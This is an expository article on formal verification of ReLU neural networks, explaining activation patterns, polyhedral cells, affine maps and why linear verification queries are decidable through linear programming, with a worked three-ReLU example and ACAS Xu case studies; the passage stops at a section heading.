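# Activation patterns and the decidability of ReLU network verification

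## ReLU networks, verification queries and linear programs

A neural network computes a function from one list of numbers to another. Its constants, the weights and biases, come from training on examples, and an engineer can learn very little about how the network will behave by reading them. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that the function has a stated property at every input in a region, or to find an input where the property fails. For networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, a computer can always settle the question if the property is linear. Each ReLU has only two ways of behaving, both linear, so a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combined behaviours, and linear programming, a standard technique, can check them one at a time.

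Much of the early work used the same case study, a prototype of ACAS Xu, which is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored neural networks as a replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, too many interacting units to check by eye, and a wrong advisory could lead to a collision.

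### Layers, ReLUs and phases

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers, without loops. Each layer takes the vector of values from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b of biases, and applies a fixed activation function to every entry of the result. With the ReLU as activation function, layer i computes

vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ·vᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where ReLU(s) = max(0, s).

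The final layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. A map of the form W·v + b, a linear map plus a constant, is called an affine map. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) assume that all weights and biases are rational numbers, that is, fractions of integers. This assumption does not restrict us in practice, since every finite floating-point number is rational, and it will matter for exact computation.

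A ReLU's pre-activation s is the weighted sum plus bias that enters it, and its output is z = max(0, s). The ReLU has two phases: active, when s ≥ 0 and z = s, and inactive, when s ≤ 0 and z = 0. The phases overlap at s = 0, and *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) lets a ReLU at that point count as being in either phase. The overlap is harmless because both phases give z = 0 there, and it is useful in practice because both phases can then be described using only ≤, ≥ and =.

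An activation pattern assigns a phase to every ReLU in the network. It is written as a string of 1s (active) and 0s (inactive), with one digit per ReLU in a fixed order.

A network with three ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output y:

- s1 = x1 + x2, z1 = ReLU(s1)
- s2 = x1 − x2, z2 = ReLU(s2)
- s3 = z1 + z2 − 1, z3 = ReLU(s3)
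- y = z1 + z2 − 2·z3

The third ReLU depends on the first two, so the network has more than one layer of ReLUs. The output depends directly on z1 and z2 as well as z3, which a strictly layered network would not allow. Ehlers's more general definition of a network, as a weighted graph without loops, allows these direct connections.

At the input (0, 1/2), the first two pre-activations are s1 = 1/2 and s2 = −1/2, so z1 = 1/2 and z2 = 0. Then s3 = −1/2, z3 = 0 and y = 1/2. Only the first ReLU is active, so the pattern is 100. At (3/4, 1/4), the pre-activations are s1 = 1, s2 = 1/2 and s3 = 1/2. All are positive, so the pattern is 111 and y = 1 + 1/2 − 2·(1/2) = 1/2. At the corner (1, 1), s1 = 2, s2 = 0 and s3 = 1, which gives y = 0. Because s2 is zero, this input fits both 111 and 101.

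### Queries and their two answers

A property of a network f usually has the form "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls P the precondition and Q the postcondition. P specifies the inputs under study, and Q specifies the condition their outputs should satisfy. Verifiers negate the property and search for an x with P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false, or conclude that there is none (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

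The verification query asks whether some input in the region makes the network violate its specification. The answer SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an input, called a counterexample, exists. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds throughout the region. Newcomers often find the labels confusing because UNSAT is the desired answer, but the convention is now general. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a specification file in the field's annual contest defines what would count as a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the file is unsatisfiable.

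One of the ACAS Xu properties shows how a property becomes a query. As Albarghouthi states it, the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. Low scores are good, so doing nothing should score low when the intruder is slow and distant. The query keeps the three conditions on the input and reverses the one on the output, so the task is to find out whether any input meets all three conditions and produces a score of 1,500 or more.

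Every condition in that query is a linear inequality, and the decidability argument relies on this restriction. The inequalities on the inputs describe the region, and those on the outputs describe the violation. Ehlers formally states the problem with both sets in a single list of linear constraints, all of which must hold at once.

Some properties can be violated in several ways. An image classifier with ten classes is robust around a given picture if no small change to the picture alters the predicted class. It fails if such a change lets any of the nine rival classes score at least as high as the correct one, so the violation is an "or" of nine linear conditions. A verifier can check each condition with a separate query, and if all nine come back UNSAT, the classifier is robust there. Ehlers notes that the logical combination can instead be built into the network as extra nodes, so that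 one inequality on one new output expresses the whole condition.

For the three-ReLU network the region is the square −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and three queries will serve as examples:

| Query | Property in question | Violation to search for | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | y < 3/2 on the whole square | y ≥ 3/2 | UNSAT |
| B | y < 3/4 on the whole square | y ≥ 3/4 | SAT |
| C | y > −1/2 on the whole square | y ≤ −1/2 | UNSAT |

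Such a query is hardly longer in the competition's standard format than in the table. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) shows a file with bounds on the inputs followed by a constraint on the outputs. The network is in a separate file. Query B has five inequalities, two for each input and one for y.

### Why testing does not settle a query

Running the network on many inputs can show that a query is SAT, since one violating input is enough, but not that it is UNSAT, because the square contains infinitely many points and testing covers only finitely many. The three evaluations above gave y = 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which violate none of the three properties, yet the property behind query B is false. Katz and colleagues similarly judge the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work on ACAS Xu insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour anywhere.

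Testing a ReLU network on a fine grid can sometimes establish a property for all inputs, but this requires a proven limit on how steeply the output can change, as well as continuity. That limit is itself a theorem about the network, which somebody has to derive from the weights, and it is what covers the gaps between the test points. Testing every input is possible in principle, because a real computer stores only finitely many numbers, but there are too many combinations to test in practice. Two 32-bit inputs allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network allow up to about 10⁴⁸.

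A separate difficulty is that networks normally run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions of real numbers, as Roy and colleagues point out. The decidability argument is about the real-valued function.

### Linear programs

A linear program is a finite list of linear inequalities in real-valued variables, often with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. An equation counts as two inequalities, one in each direction. The task is to find a point that satisfies every inequality, or the best such point if there is a quantity to optimise. Verification mostly requires only determining whether such a point exists.

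The classical way to answer this question is the simplex method. Suppose that x1 ≤ 1/4, x2 ≤ 1/2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Write t for x1 + x2 and start with all variables at 0. Since t must be at least 1, the method raises it to 1 by raising x1 to 1, but this breaks the limit on x1. The next step lowers x1 to 1/4 and raises x2 to 3/4 to keep t at 1, but now x2 is above its limit of 1/2. Lowering x2 would require a smaller t or a larger x1, and both are already at their limits, so the method stops and reports that the inequalities have no solution. If the limit on x2 were 1, the same steps would have ended with a solution, x1 = 1/4 and x2 = 3/4.

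Katz and colleagues note that the simplex method is sound, meaning that its verdicts are correct, and complete, meaning that a verdict can always be reached. With suitable rules for choosing which variable to adjust next, it also always terminates. If the inequalities have rational coefficients, every step only adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides fractions, so a computer can carry out the calculation without rounding. Albarghouthi observes that constraints with rational coefficients have a rational solution whenever they have any solution. Ehlers notes that linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem, although the simplex method, which takes exponential time in the worst case, is often faster in practice than the polynomial-time algorithms.

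The constraints of a linear program cannot describe a ReLU exactly. If two points satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so does their midpoint. The pairs (s, z) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are both correct pre-activation and output values for a ReLU, but their midpoint (0, 1/2) is not, because a ReLU with pre-activation 0 outputs 0. Once the phase is fixed, linear constraints are enough. They are "s ≥ 0 and z = s" for the active phase and "s ≤ 0 and z = 0" for the inactive phase.

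### What "decidable" means

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single procedure can answer any question in the class correctly in finitely many steps. Here the class contains every query about a ReLU network with rational weights, where rational linear inequalities define the region and the violation. Testing is not a decision procedure for this class, because no finite number of tests can establish that a query is UNSAT. A tool that sometimes reports "unknown" is not a decision procedure either.

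Bollig proves decidability for a much richer language of specifications, in which a formula may compare several networks and alternate "for all" with "there exists". His proof translates networks into formulas of linear real arithmetic (the logic of linear inequalities over the reals) and those formulas into automata that read real numbers digit by digit. For the queries considered here, phases and linear programs are enough. Bollig also shows that if sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU are added to the permitted activation functions, the problem for his language becomes equivalent to deciding real arithmetic with the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether that theory is decidable, and the question is still open.

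Decidability guarantees an answer but puts no useful limit on how long it takes to compute. Bollig shows that the problem is NP-complete even for simple queries of the kind above, which places it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case. This difficulty had already appeared in 2017, when Katz and colleagues tested the property about the slow and distant intruder on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. They proved it for 41 and ran out of time on the other four. A decision procedure with enough time would still settle those four queries.

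### Solvers that search over phases

Before 2017, general-purpose solvers could in principle handle such queries if the user wrote each ReLU as an "or" of its two phases, but in practice there were too many combinations to search. Katz and colleagues report that the dedicated tools of the time managed only very small networks, for instance a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Two solvers from 2017 search over the phases directly. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method so that it can work on ReLU constraints directly and choose a phase only when it has to. Planet, by Ehlers, uses a Boolean logic solver to propose phases and a linear-programming solver to check whether they can still lead to a solution. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still splits hard queries into cases, though most of its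 sophistication lies in computing bounds that make the splits unnecessary.

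## How a fixed activation pattern makes the network affine on a polyhedron

Solvers can search over phases because a complete choice of phases removes every nonlinearity from a ReLU network. The network then reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which combine into a single affine map. The chosen phases also give linear inequalities that describe the inputs for which this map is correct.

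### Phases as matrices of 0s and 1s

Take one layer whose input is the vector z′, so that its pre-activations are s = W·z′ + b. An active ReLU in effect multiplies its pre-activation by 1, and an inactive one multiplies it by 0. If we put these 1s and 0s on the diagonal of a square matrix D, with 0s everywhere else, the layer becomes

z = D(W·z′ + b).

Normally, each matrix D depends on the input, and this is the network's only source of nonlinearity. Fixing the activation pattern makes every D constant. Gokavarapu (2025) calls these matrices masks in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*.

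Suppose the network has k hidden layers followed by an output layer without ReLUs. Write v₀ = x for the input, vᵢ for the output of hidden layer i and Dᵢ for its mask. If the previous layer's output is already an affine function of the input, vᵢ₋₁ = Aᵢ₋₁·x + cᵢ₋₁, then substitution gives vᵢ = Aᵢ·x + cᵢ, where

Aᵢ = Dᵢ·Wᵢ·Aᵢ₋₁ and cᵢ = Dᵢ(Wᵢ·cᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The recursion starts with A₀ equal to the identity matrix and c₀ = 0. After the output layer, the network has become y = A·x + c, with

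A = Wₖ₊₁·Dₖ·Wₖ ··· D₁·W₁ and c = Wₖ₊₁·cₖ + bₖ₊₁.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) also writes c as a sum, in which each layer's bias is multiplied by all the later weights and masks. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) shortens the calculation by appending a constant 1 to every layer's vector. The biases then become an extra column of the weight matrices, and a single matrix product yields both A and c.

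The three-ReLU network needs a small adjustment before the formula applies, because its output uses z1 and z2 directly and so skips a layer. Huchette and colleagues point out that extra units can carry such values through the layers in between. One extra unit is enough here, t = ReLU(z1 + z2). Since z1 and z2 are never negative, t always equals z1 + z2, and its entry in the mask can stay at 1. Written row by row, the weights are

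- W₁ = [1, 1; 1, −1] and b₁ = (0, 0), which produce s1 and s2
- W₂ = [1, 1; 1, 1] and b₂ = (−1, 0), which produce s3 and the value carried by t
- W₃ = [−2, 1] and b₃ = 0, which produce y

For the pattern 101, D₁ has the diagonal (1, 0) and D₂ has the diagonal (1, 1). The first layer outputs (x1 + x2, 0). The second layer has pre-activations x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 + x2, and D₂ keeps both. The output is y = −2·(x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 + x2) = 2 − x1 − x2.

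### One inequality for each ReLU

This map gives the network's true output only at inputs for which every ReLU really is in its assigned phase. The same recursion describes those inputs. The pre-activations of layer i are

Wᵢ·vᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ = (Wᵢ·Aᵢ₋₁)·x + (Wᵢ·cᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

so each ReLU has a vector g and a number h such that s = g·x + h. The pattern requires g·x + h ≥ 0 if the ReLU is active and g·x + h ≤ 0 if it is inactive. A network with n ReLUs thus yields n linear inequalities in x. Their solutions form the pattern's cell, which is a polyhedron because finitely many linear inequalities define it.

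ReLUs deep in the network also give linear inequalities, even though their pre-activations are nonlinear functions of the input. For a ReLU in layer i, the only masks in g and h are those of earlier layers, which the pattern fixes.

In the running network, for example, the third ReLU's pre-activation is zero where z1 + z2 = 1. If the first two ReLUs are both active, this equation becomes x1 = 1/2. If only the first is active, it becomes x1 + x2 = 1, and if only the second is active, x1 − x2 = 1. If neither is active, it becomes 0 = 1, which has no solution. Within the square, the boundary between the third ReLU's two phases therefore follows straight segments from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, −1/2) to (0, −1), bending exactly where another ReLU changes phase.

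*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) uses the established name "bent hyperplane" for such a boundary. It can cross itself or consist of separate pieces, and in one of the paper's examples it forms a closed ring of six segments. Each segment is straight because it lies within a single cell of the earlier layers.

### The eight patterns of the running network

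The table gives the inequalities and the map for each pattern of the three-ReLU network. The last column gives the corners of the part of each cell inside the square.

| Pattern | From s1 | From s2 | From s3 | Map | Cell within the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 − 1 ≥ 0 | y = 2 − 2·x1 | (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1), (1, −1), (1/2, −1/2) |
| 110 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 − 1 ≤ 0 | y = 2·x1 | (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, −1/2) |
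| 101 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0 | y = 2 − x1 − x2 | (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1), (0, 1) |
| 100 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1), (−1, 1) |
| 011 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 − 1 ≥ 0 | y = 2 − x1 + x2 | (1/2, −1/2), (1, −1), (0, −1) |
| 010 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 − 1 ≤ 0 | y = x1 − x2 | (0, 0), (1/2, −1/2), (0, −1), (−1, −1) |
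| 001 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | −1 ≥ 0 | y = 2 | empty |
| 000 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | −1 ≤ 0 | y = 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) |

Seven of the eight cells contain inputs, and the cell of 001 is empty. When the first two ReLUs are inactive, z1 and z2 are both 0, so s3 = −1 and the third ReLU must be inactive too. The masks still produce a map for this pattern, y = 2. A solver that kept the maps but dropped the phase inequalities would treat 2 as a possible output and return SAT for query A (y ≥ 3/2), even though the network's output never exceeds 1 on the square.

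The inequalities matter just as much for patterns that do occur. At (−1, 0), the affine map for pattern 111 gives y = 4, but the network outputs 0 because that input is in the cell for pattern 000.

Huchette and colleagues describe the same effect in a network with two layers of two ReLUs. If both ReLUs in the first layer are inactive, the pre-activations in the second layer equal its biases, 4 and 5. These are positive, so both ReLUs in the second layer are active, and the other three activation patterns for that layer cannot occur. More generally, if only r ReLUs are active in some layer, the rest of the network depends on the input only through the outputs of those r ReLUs, and it is constant when r = 0.

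### Keeping s and z as variables

The inequalities in the table use only the inputs as variables. Alternatively, every pre-activation and every ReLU output can remain a variable of its own. For the pattern 101 the constraints are then

- s1 = x1 + x2, s2 = x1 − x2, s3 = z1 + z2 − 1 and y = z1 + z2 − 2·z3, from the network
- s1 ≥ 0 and z1 = s1, because the first ReLU is active
- s2 ≤ 0 and z2 = 0, because the second is inactive
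- s3 ≥ 0 and z3 = s3, because the third is active

These constraints define a polyhedron in nine dimensions, one for each variable. Gokavarapu recovers the cell by projecting this polyhedron onto x, keeping only the input coordinates of each point. The projection of a polyhedron is also a polyhedron, and Fourier–Motzkin elimination can compute its inequalities by removing one variable at a time. Substitution is enough here because the seven equations determine the other seven variables from x1 and x2. The result is the row for 101 in the table.

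The longer description is usually more convenient for a solver. The equations on its first line are the same for every pattern, so changing one ReLU's phase replaces only two constraints. In the description that uses only x, the same change can alter the inequality of every later ReLU. For instance, going from 111 to 011 changes only the first ReLU's phase, but the third ReLU's inequality changes from 2·x1 − 1 ≥ 0 to x1 − x2 − 1 ≥ 0. The longer description also lets a solver leave some phases open, whereas the g and h of a deep ReLU are undefined until all the phases before it are known.

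The longer description uses more variables. For an ACAS Xu network, the description in x has 300 inequalities in five variables, while the longer one has 610 variables: five inputs, 300 pre-activations, 300 ReLU outputs and five scores. Its equations are simple, however, because each pre-activation depends directly only on the layer before it.

### The cells cover every input

The table completely describes the example network, as the corresponding table would for any ReLU network, because every input lies in the cell of at least one pattern, and on each cell the network computes that pattern's affine map.

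To prove the first claim, we run the network on any input x and record a 1 for every ReLU whose pre-activation is at least 0, and a 0 for every other ReLU. With these phases, the masks reproduce the true output of each layer, so every expression g·x + h equals the true pre-activation of its ReLU and has the sign that the recorded phase requires. The input x therefore satisfies all the inequalities of the recorded pattern.

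For the second claim, suppose that x satisfies all the inequalities of some pattern. The masked formula for the first layer starts from the true input, so it gives the true pre-activations. If the pattern marks a ReLU as active, its inequality gives s ≥ 0, so 1·s = max(0, s). If the pattern marks it as inactive, the inequality gives s ≤ 0, so 0·s = max(0, s). The masked output of the first layer is therefore the true output. The second layer then starts from correct values, so the same argument applies to it and to each later layer. Therefore, A·x + c is the network's true output at x.

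The second half of the proof uses each ReLU's inequality exactly once, to replace the maximum with multiplication by 0 or 1. Without that inequality, the replacement fails, as it did for 001.

Gokavarapu states the theorem using the longer description. The assignments to x, s and z that satisfy the network's exact equations form the union of the 2ⁿ pattern polyhedra. Projecting this union onto the inputs and outputs gives the graph of the network.

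Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, reach a similar result in a different way. They call a function piecewise linear if finitely many convex polytopes partition its domain and the function is affine on each of them. A ReLU layer has this property and composition preserves it, so the whole network has it too. They represent a network as a finite list of polytopes, each paired with its affine map.

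They computed such lists for two-dimensional slices of an aircraft collision-avoidance network's input space and used them to plot its advisories exactly. Within each piece, the border between two advisories is a straight line. One plot showed a band of intruder positions, behind and to the left of the aircraft, where the network advises a weak left turn towards the intruder.

### Ties at zero

Neighbouring cells in the table share their borders, so the cells do not quite partition the square. On these borders some ReLU has s = 0, and both of its phases apply.

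Gokavarapu proves that when two of the polyhedra overlap, the overlap is a face of each. A face is the part of a polyhedron where certain of its inequalities hold as equations, and the faces of a polygon include its sides and corners. Suppose a point of the longer description satisfies two different patterns. For each ReLU on which the patterns differ, the point satisfies both s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0, so s = 0 and z = 0. For every other ReLU, the two patterns impose the same constraints. The overlap is therefore the part of each polyhedron where s = 0 for every ReLU on which the patterns differ. The two maps agree on the overlap because both equal the network's output there.

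The patterns 111 and 101, for example, differ only in the second ReLU. Their cells share the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1), where x1 = x2 and so their maps, 2 − 2·x1 and 2 − x1 − x2, are equal. At the origin s1 and s2 are both zero while s3 = −1, so the cells of 110, 100, 010 and 000 meet there. Their maps are 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0, and all four give y = 0 at the origin.

Some authors call a ReLU active only if s > 0, so it is inactive at s = 0. Vincent and Schwager use that definition but replace > with ≥ in the cell's inequalities, so each cell includes its border.

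Ties can also produce cells with no interior. Suppose we change the bias of the third ReLU from −1 to 0, so that s3 = z1 + z2. The pattern 100 then requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ x2, so its cell within the square is only the segment from (0, 0) to (−1, 1). Huchette and colleagues do not count such a flat cell as a proper linear region, because it lies entirely on the boundary of other cells. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026), which studies networks without biases, also keeps only the patterns of full-dimensional cells.

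Without the flat cells, the remaining cells still cover every input. Finitely many flat sets cannot fill a disc, however small, so every input has points of full-dimensional cells arbitrarily close to it. There are finitely many of these cells and each contains its boundary, so one of them contains the input.

In the modified network, s3 is 0 wherever the first two ReLUs are inactive, so the patterns 000 and 001 have the same full-dimensional cell. Both patterns' affine maps give y = 0 on this cell, as the theorem requires.

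*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) proposes sign sequences because a string of 0s and 1s cannot record that a ReLU is at a tie. A sign sequence uses 1 for a positive pre-activation, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. In the original three-ReLU network, the segment between 111 and 101 has the sequence (1, 0, 1), apart from its endpoint at (1/2, 1/2), and the origin has (0, 0, −1). Gaines and Bi use the fact that, for almost all choices of weights, each 0 in the sequence lowers the dimension by one, as the segment's one 0 and the origin's two illustrate.

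### Marching from cell to cell

By the theorem, a finite list of cells and maps exists, but checking all 2ⁿ patterns to find it would be wasteful, since many may have empty cells. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, introduced an algorithm that builds the list one cell at a time by moving between neighbours. Their 2022 version adds a proof that the algorithm is correct.

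RPM starts from an input in the interior of some cell, runs the network on it and reads off the pattern. The pattern's cell cannot be empty because it contains this input. The masked products then give one inequality per ReLU, along with the affine map.

Many of these inequalities are redundant, so the cell stays the same without them. RPM first removes duplicates. It then tests each remaining inequality a·x ≤ b by solving a linear program that maximises a·x subject to the others. If the maximum is at most b, the others imply the inequality, and RPM discards it.

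In the cell of pattern 101, for instance, the other inequalities force x1 + x2 to be at least 1, so x1 + x2 ≥ 0 is redundant. The inequality x1 − x2 ≤ 0 is essential, because the point (1, 0) violates it but satisfies all the others. Testing for redundancy takes one linear program per ReLU in the worst case. Vincent and Schwager found that a faster check, which encloses the cell in a box, identifies about 90% of the redundant inequalities in practice.

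A theorem of Gaines and Bi helps explain why so few inequalities are essential. For almost all weights, the cells of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the average would be at most ten, while each cell has 300 inequalities. In the running example, nine borders separate the seven cells, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6 neighbours, and the bound is 4.

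Each essential inequality that comes from a ReLU marks a side of the cell, with a neighbouring cell beyond it. Flipping the phase of that ReLU does not always give the neighbour's pattern, because other ReLUs may change phase at the same side. In the modified network with s3 = z1 + z2, crossing the line x1 + x2 = 0 out of the cell of 000 makes the first ReLU active. Flipping it alone would give 100, whose cell is only a segment. But s3, which was 0 throughout the old cell, now equals x1 + x2 and is positive, so the third ReLU must become active too, and the neighbour's pattern is 101.

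Vincent and Schwager use the continuity of the pre-activations to work out which phases can change. If a ReLU's pre-activation is nonzero in the interior of the shared side, it keeps its sign just beyond that side, so the phase stays the same. RPM therefore checks only the ReLUs whose inequality defines the side it is crossing and those whose pre-activation is 0 throughout the old cell. It goes through these layer by layer, recomputes each inequality using the new phases of the earlier layers, and chooses the phase that fits the far side. If the recomputed pre-activation is 0 throughout the new cell, RPM sets the phase to inactive. Vincent and Schwager report that this step is very fast even for networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs.

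RPM adds each new pattern to a list of cells to visit and stops when the list is empty. On the original three-ReLU network, a march from (3/4, 1/4) starts with pattern 111. It finds 110, 101 and 011 across the three sides, then 100 and 010 from 110, and finally 000 from 100. It never finds the empty pattern 001, because no side of any cell leads to it. Since a path through shared sides connects any two full-dimensional cells, the march reaches all of them.

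A verifier can check the property on each cell as soon as RPM produces it and stop at the first violation. Vincent and Schwager tested this on four ACAS Xu networks, with the property that the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In the two networks that violate the property, RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds. The fastest earlier exact method, which has to process the whole network layer by layer before returning a result, took 5 to 7 seconds. For the two networks that satisfy the property, RPM had to check every cell and took about 20 and 32 seconds, compared with 9 and 17 for that method and 231 and 366 for Reluplex. Four networks are a small sample, but the results fit RPM's design, because stopping early saves time only when there is a violation.

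A full march can take very long even with few inputs. Vincent and Schwager needed 44 hours to list 93,298 cells for a two-input network that models an aircraft taxiing under camera-based control. When only some cells matter, the march can be restricted to those. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) does this for networks trained to separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, where the cells that matter are those the boundary of the safe set passes through. Its algorithm removes redundant inequalities and crosses shared sides as RPM does, but it enters only cells that meet the boundary. It is guaranteed to find all these cells only if the boundary is connected, since a march along one piece of the boundary might never reach another.

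## Why the query reduces to finitely many linear programs and is therefore decidable

Marching finds only patterns that occur, but it needs careful handling of ties and shared sides. A proof of decidability can use a cruder method that solves a linear program for each of the 2ⁿ patterns, including those with empty cells. Nobody would verify an ACAS Xu network this way, but the method is easy to prove correct. Katz and colleagues use it to prove that Reluplex can always reach an answer, by describing a run in which the solver first splits on every ReLU and then applies the simplex method to each resulting case.

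### The procedure

The procedure takes a network with n ReLUs and rational weights, a region described by linear inequalities, and a specification. There may be several alternative ways of violating the specification, each of them a list of linear inequalities that must hold together. For every pattern and every alternative, the procedure writes down one linear program, which contains

- the network's equations
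- the phase constraints of the pattern
- the inequalities of the region
- the inequalities of the chosen alternative

The procedure returns SAT as soon as it finds a linear program with a solution, and UNSAT if none has one. With m alternatives, it solves at most m·2ⁿ linear programs.

Two of the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues tested illustrate how to count the alternatives. The first concerns an intruder directly ahead, and a network violates it if "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four other advisories. All four inequalities must hold together, so they form a single alternative. The second property requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and well off to one side. A network violates it if any of the other four advisories scores as low or lower, which gives four alternatives. The region also has two parts, since the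 intruder's angle is either between 0.7 and 3.14 radians or between −3.14 and −0.7. Each combination of a part and an alternative needs its own linear program, so there are eight programs for each activation pattern.

### Why it halts and why both answers are right

The procedure halts because its list of programs is finite and the solver finishes each one. The list is finite because the network has finitely many ReLUs, each ReLU has two phases, and the specification has finitely many alternatives. To show that the solver finishes each program, Katz and colleagues cite Bland's rule, which has the simplex method pick the variable with the lowest index whenever several are eligible for the next step. This prevents the method from returning to a configuration it has already left, and since there are only finitely many configurations, it must stop. Rational weights let a computer carry out every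 step exactly.

To prove that a SAT answer is correct, suppose the linear program for some pattern and some alternative has a solution with input x and output y. Then x lies in the pattern's cell, and y is the network's true output for x. The region's inequalities place x in the region, and the alternative's inequalities make y a violation, so x is a counterexample. This argument requires each phase to be exact, meaning that every pair (s, z) that satisfies the phase's constraints must match what a real ReLU computes.

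To prove that an UNSAT answer is correct, suppose that a counterexample x exists. The cells cover every input, so x lies in the cell of some pattern, and its output violates the specification in at least one of the listed ways. The program for that pattern and that alternative therefore has a solution, and a correct solver will find one. So if every program is infeasible, no counterexample exists. This direction requires that every real number s fit at least one phase and that the list of alternatives include every possible violation.

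Gokavarapu's theorem states that the exact constraints describe the union of the pattern polyhedra. The proof that SAT answers are correct uses the fact that every point of the union satisfies the exact constraints, and the proof for UNSAT answers uses the converse. If a method tries only some of the patterns, its SAT answers remain reliable but its UNSAT answers do not. Replacing each ReLU with a relaxation, which admits false behaviours along with all the true ones, keeps UNSAT answers reliable but makes SAT answers unreliable.

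Overlapping phases are harmless, since at worst two programs find the same counterexample, but a gap between phases can make the procedure miss one. Suppose we wrote the phases with strict inequalities, s > 0 and s < 0, and asked whether the three-ReLU network can reach y ≥ 1. It can, for instance at (1/2, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1/2 and y = 1. But the output reaches 1 only where z1 + z2 = 1, and there s3 = 0, which neither strict phase allows. All eight programs would be infeasible, and the procedure would wrongly answer UNSAT. Bollig avoids both the gap and the overlap by using z = 0 for s ≤ 0 and z = s for s > 0.

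### Query A by enumeration

Query A is whether the three-ReLU network can produce y ≥ 3/2 on the square. The network has eight activation patterns and the query has one alternative, so there are eight linear programs. The table shows what y ≥ 3/2 requires of the inputs, alongside a cell constraint that contradicts that requirement.

| Pattern | Map | y ≥ 3/2 requires | The cell requires | Largest y in the cell |
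|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | y = 2 − 2·x1 | x1 ≤ 1/4 | x1 ≥ 1/2 | 1 |
| 110 | y = 2·x1 | x1 ≥ 3/4 | x1 ≤ 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | y = 2 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1/2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 1 |
| 100 | y = x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| 011 | y = 2 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 ≤ 1/2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 1 |
| 010 | y = x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 3/2 | x1 − x2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| 001 | y = 2 | 2 ≥ 3/2, which is true | −1 ≥ 0, which is false | the cell is empty |
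| 000 | y = 0 | 0 ≥ 3/2, which is false | – | 0 |

Every program is infeasible, so the answer is UNSAT.

None of the eight contradictions uses the bounds on x1 and x2, so y stays below 3/2 on the whole plane. The answer to query C (y ≤ −1/2) does depend on the bounds. For the pattern 111, the violation requires x1 ≥ 5/4, which the cell's own inequalities allow and only the bound x1 ≤ 1 rules out. At (5/4, 0), just outside the square, the network outputs −1/2.

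For query B (y ≥ 3/4), the procedure can stop after one linear program. The pattern 111 allows x1 to vary between 1/2 and 5/8, and the point (5/8, 0) gives y = 3/4.

### Strict violations

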